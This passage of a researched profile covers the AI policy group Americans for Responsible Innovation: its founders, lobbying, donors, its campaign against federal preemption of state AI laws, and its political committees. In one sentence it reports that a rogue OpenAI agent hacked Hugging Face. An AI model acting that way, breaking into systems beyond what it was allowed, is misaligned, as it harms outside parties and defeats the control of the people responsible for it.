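The last proposal was for databases of AI incidents, an idea from cybersecurity. Robusto's memo, written about ten months after the launch, describes a national hub at NIST that would collect voluntary reports from developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI. People reporting could keep their names from everyone except the hub's staff, and the forms would require as little information as possible. NIST's researchers would sort the incidents into types and use them to write standards. The hub would accept reports of near misses as well as actual harm, ranging from discrimination by tenant-screening software, over which one company agreed to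 pay more than $2 million, to terrorists using AI to make weapons.

Robusto names two federal models. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, is a public catalogue of software flaws. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers. Pilots have a good reason to use it, because a prompt report can protect them from a penalty for an honest mistake. Robusto would offer AI workers confidentiality and protection from employer retaliation, but an AI company would still have little to gain from reporting its own failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven design questions for such systems, including who should report and for what purpose.

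In their launch statement, Carson and Gastfriend divided ARI's work into three areas. "Current harms" included algorithmic bias and election interference. "National security" covered export controls and America's ability to compete. "Emerging risks" were threats that had only begun to appear and might develop unpredictably as AI improved. The suppliers group and the cloud checks mostly belong to national security, while audits and incident reports could serve all three. None of the five proposals would have required a company to get a licence before building a model, the policy that critics of effective altruism had attacked most directly the previous autumn.

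### Effective altruism's influence in Washington

A week before Matsakis's article, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

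Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Congress to focus on distant catastrophes instead of the harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as the neglected problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest, which would make a law about the wrong risks a serious mistake.

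The critics also thought the network's policies would help large AI companies. Raji argued that only a few firms could cope with a licensing system, so licences would protect them from competition. Open Philanthropy had links to two of those firms. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies but not on start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director said the organization did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, although Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes.

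Levine and Raji may both be right about licensing, at different stages of a company's life. Under a rule that applies only above some level of capability, a small start-up needs no licence at first but has to pay for one once it tries to catch up with the leaders. On influence, Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Open Philanthropy's $3 million was small by comparison, though a fellow can help write a bill from inside a senator's office, unlike a lobbyist.

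Politico did not mention ARI, but Matsakis did, and she noted that Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. When she wrote that lawmakers also needed to hear from people "outside this bubble", however, she named two other groups, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute.

ARI does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but it seems to have designed its launch with such complaints in mind. Carson told Axios that the Republicans and libertarians on the group's board would help "show that our approach has broad support across the political spectrum". The advisory board included Diane Rinaldo, a former acting head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Douglass Calidas, who had worked for the Democratic senators Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar,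 would handle relations with Congress. The founders also stressed that they took no industry money and listed current harms first among their subjects.

At least on paper, the work on current harms addressed Raji and Venkatasubramanian's complaint more directly than the politically mixed board did. The board was a good answer to a charge of partisanship, but their complaint was about a focus on distant catastrophes, which can worry Republicans as much as Democrats.

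In March 2024, the best defence Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had was its funding. If the founders' accounts are right, Open Philanthropy had not paid for the group, although one of its two funders was, in Axios's words, "an effective altruist". That defence no longer holds, because Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists it as a supporter. ARI's current rule bars money from for-profit corporations and from abroad, but allows grants from a foundation whose main donor has invested in an AI company.

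The fear that effective altruists had taken over Washington was also soon out of date. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, described a campaign against strict AI rules led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the newer players. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said the year before that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent before supporting it.

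## Executive director of ARI, March 2024 to December 2026

Gastfriend has been executive director of ARI since its launch, but its president, Brad Carson, usually represents it in public. Carson moderates the group's events, testifies to Congress, leads its open letters and gives most of the interviews. ARI does not seem to have published a description of Gastfriend's duties. The clearest evidence of his work is in election filings, which he signs as treasurer of ARI's political action committee.

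ARI's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2024 names two lobbyists, Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam, but not Gastfriend (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Calidas also led the development of ARI's policies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Doug Calidas*. Thallam had worked on federal rulemaking at the White House budget office and for a Senate committee (Committee on House Administration Democrats, *Short Biography*, 2024).

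Gastfriend argued for his views at length as a student, but he has published very little of his own writing at ARI. The main text is the launch statement, in which he and Carson promised policies that "safeguard the public while fostering innovation". ARI's website also puts his name and picture on press releases, which can make them look like his own writing. For example, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum* (Gastfriend, 2024) quotes Carson and five members of Congress but not Gastfriend.

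Still, Gastfriend shares responsibility for ARI's policy positions. ARI says its leadership team is responsible for them, and it lists only the two founders under "Leadership". The positions are based on ten principles, including regulating according to risk, keeping America's lead and moving quickly. Two others, avoiding regulatory capture and counteracting concentration, address critics' complaint in 2023 that AI safety rules would protect the biggest companies.

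### Staff, lobbying and donors

At the start of 2024, ARI hoped to have eight to ten staff by the end of the year. On 25 November 2026, its team page listed 34 people besides the founders, one of them a non-resident fellow. Half have "policy" in their titles, and five work in government affairs. The advisory board now includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Tim Ryan, a former Democratic congressman. Diane Rinaldo, whom ARI named as an adviser at the launch, is no longer on the board. The advisers have no authority over ARI's decisions.

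ARI reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. Part of that work concerned the coming year's budget for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, so it fits the funding campaign ARI had started in the spring. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, puts ARI's total lobbying spending from April 2024 to early 2026 at $2.81 million. That averages roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter, so spending probably rose after 2024, but Legis1 does not explain how it calculated the total.

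Legis1 also lists $980,000 in payments to three outside firms, most of it to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. In January 2026 ARI hired a fourth, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose two lobbyists had never lobbied the federal government or worked in Congress. Legis1 interpreted the hire as ARI choosing technical knowledge of AI over connections. That might be right, but the firm's registration described its business only as "consulting and government affairs".

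ARI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities and does not have to publish its donors. It still names three organisations (Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action) and a few individuals, including both founders, but not the amounts they gave. The only large gift whose amount is public came from Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million over two years.

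That is $1.5 million a year, a large sum for a group that two people had started with their own money. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", whereas ARI had listed current harms first in its launch statement. The grant was for general support, so ARI could spend it on either. ARI says it runs "fully independently of our donors", but it has not published a breakdown of its income, which would show how much it depends on Open Philanthropy.

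### Work in Congress

ARI held its first large event, the AI Policy Impact Forum, at the US Capitol Visitor Center on 22 May 2024. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Joni Ernst, and three Democratic representatives, Ted Lieu, Jim Himes and Don Beyer, took part, and Carson moderated.

The speakers wanted different things. Young, who had just helped write a Senate "roadmap" on AI, asked the committees to turn it into bills. Himes wanted to start with a federal privacy law, arguing that it is hard to regulate a technology built on data before deciding who owns the data. Beyer hoped Congress would put parts of President Biden's executive order on AI into law. Ernst supported guardrails as long as they did not hinder future opportunities. Lieu warned that rivals would catch up with American AI much faster than they had with American fighter jets.

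Carson called the forum "a big success" as a first chance to bring lawmakers together. That seems fair for a group launched less than three months earlier, though the forum didn't commit anyone to anything. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Congress had done what Beyer hoped. Lieu went further than the others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* reported that in July 2026 he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were preparing an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow their systems.

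In October 2024 ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led a coalition letter asking Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute into law. The Commerce Department had created the institute at NIST without a statute, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. A statute could have made either step harder, but Congress had not passed one by June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and competitiveness.

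### The fight over state laws

From 2025, ARI spent much of its effort trying to stop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans had put into their budget bill, H.R. 1. The ban was a form of federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter asking Congress to drop the ban, as part of a campaign that ARI supported. ARI also lobbied on the bill, according to Legis1.

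The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Governors and state attorneys general had also objected, and the vote was so lopsided that it is hard to say how much any single letter mattered. Congress rejected preemption again later that year.

Carson made ARI's case against preemption most fully on 18 March 2026, before the Senate Commerce Committee. The hearing marked thirty years of Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, called it a "meta-law", meaning one that settles who will govern an industry but not how. When Congress passed it in 1996, 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. Courts then read the protection broadly, so they never worked out, case by case, what a platform owes the people it harms. By the time the harm was obvious, the companies were powerful enough to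 make the law very hard to change.

Preemption without federal rules would do the same for AI, in Carson's view, because it would remove the states' powers and put nothing in their place. He did not oppose preemption altogether. He would accept it as part of a real federal framework, and suggested what that could include:

- Agencies would set standards of liability for different categories of risk and revise them as the technology changed.
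- Companies that passed an independent audit would get some legal protection or an advantage in selling to the government.
- Developers would have to carry insurance priced according to how capable and risky their systems were.

The insurance idea is attractive because insurers would have a financial reason to work out how dangerous a system is, and Congress would not have to predict anything. It would probably work better for common harms than for rare disasters, where insurers have no past claims to base prices on.

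Carson also asked Congress to state that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes, before a court decided otherwise. He thought the existing law already excluded it, because a website hosts other people's words, while an AI company trains the model that produces the text.

Whether the comparison with Section 230 holds depends on how a preemption law is written. Carson called the proposals so far "a federal immunity", and a law that blocked ordinary negligence suits would be one. But Congress could stop states from writing special rules for AI while still allowing those suits, and courts could then keep developing the law as he wanted.

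In June 2026 ARI and another nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, organised a second letter, from more than 200 state lawmakers, against a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and critics called it too broad. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption to rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk, such as reporting and outside safety checks, before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. This was much closer to what Carson had said he could accept, since the bill would also create federal rules. The change came within weeks of the letter, but other critics were also pressing for it.

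That summer, ARI published a Morning Consult poll in which 71 percent of registered voters favoured stricter rules or limits on building data centres. Carson and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter asking President Trump to investigate how a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, ARI released its own governance framework.

On 10 September 2026 ARI announced a branch to work on AI policy in all 50 states. The branch would look for new bills, offer expertise to the lawmakers behind them and press for safeguards against the risks of the most advanced AI and its effects on workers and families. Carson said that ARI could no longer treat the states as "a secondary front" when industry was investing heavily in them. Until then, ARI had mostly defended the states' right to pass AI laws, and now it would help write them. It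 said it was hiring for the work, though ten weeks later no job title on its team page mentioned the states. By December the branch was too new to have produced results.

### Election money

Several campaign groups have names similar to ARI's, and its two founders have different roles in them. Gastfriend's roles are small and publicly documented. Eight days after the launch, Responsible Innovation PAC registered with the Federal Election Commission, with Gastfriend as treasurer. It raised $91,661 in 2024 and spent $68,722, according to ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Pac*. That December he registered a second committee under ARI's full name, according to ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)*. The second committee uses ARI's office address, and ARI's staff includes a PAC assistant.

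A committee of this kind collects personal donations and gives limited amounts to candidates. Gastfriend signed ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) on 10 June. The committee had taken in $163,343 since January and given $107,000 to candidates and other committees. Its contributions that spring included $1,000 each to Suzanne Bonamici, a Democratic representative from Oregon, and Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Of the four donors in the three weeks covered by the report, one worked at Anthropic and another at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. ARI's ban on corporate money does not cover personal donations from employees of AI companies.

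In 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action, according to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*. It came after Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend without limit but cannot give to candidates) that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. Stewart and Carson set up separate super PACs to support Republicans and Democrats who wanted AI rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, and a bipartisan one followed.

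Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, nearly 500 times what ARI PAC had raised that year, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A quarter of the money came from Anthropic, the only donor the group had disclosed when Axios published *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) in April.

Public First Action is formally separate from ARI, with its own 501(c)(4) status, and Gastfriend does not appear to have a role in it. So Anthropic's $20 million does not break ARI's rule against taking money from companies. But the same person is president of one group and a leader of the other, and both groups want stronger AI laws, so the formal separation will not do much to reassure anyone who worries that AI companies are buying influence over their own regulation. The other $60 million is arguably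 a bigger problem, because the law does not require Public First Action to disclose who gave it.

Industry's criticism has mostly targeted the aims of the AI safety groups as a whole. Two leaders of Leading the Future, Vlasto and Moffat, described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from its benefits and create a patchwork of state rules. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes the remark, which does not name ARI, and adds that the safety groups had less money than their opponents. Carson answered in a statement for Public First Action that voters are "firmly pro-safeguards".

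That does not address the patchwork of state laws, which is the most serious part of the charge. Legis1 counts 38 states that passed AI laws in 2025, and a small company may struggle to follow them all. The kind of federal framework Carson described in his Senate testimony is a better reply, because it would replace many of those laws. Until Congress passes one, ARI's new state branch will probably add to them.

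### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, part of what R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) called "a decisive shift in Washington". This should help ARI, since Senator Ted Cruz, one of the main supporters of preemption, will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January. Preemption will remain an issue, though, because the FRONTIER Act has a Democratic sponsor and the Trump administration has challenged state AI laws through executive action. Three weeks after the election, ARI's team page still listed Carson as president and Gastfriend as executive director.
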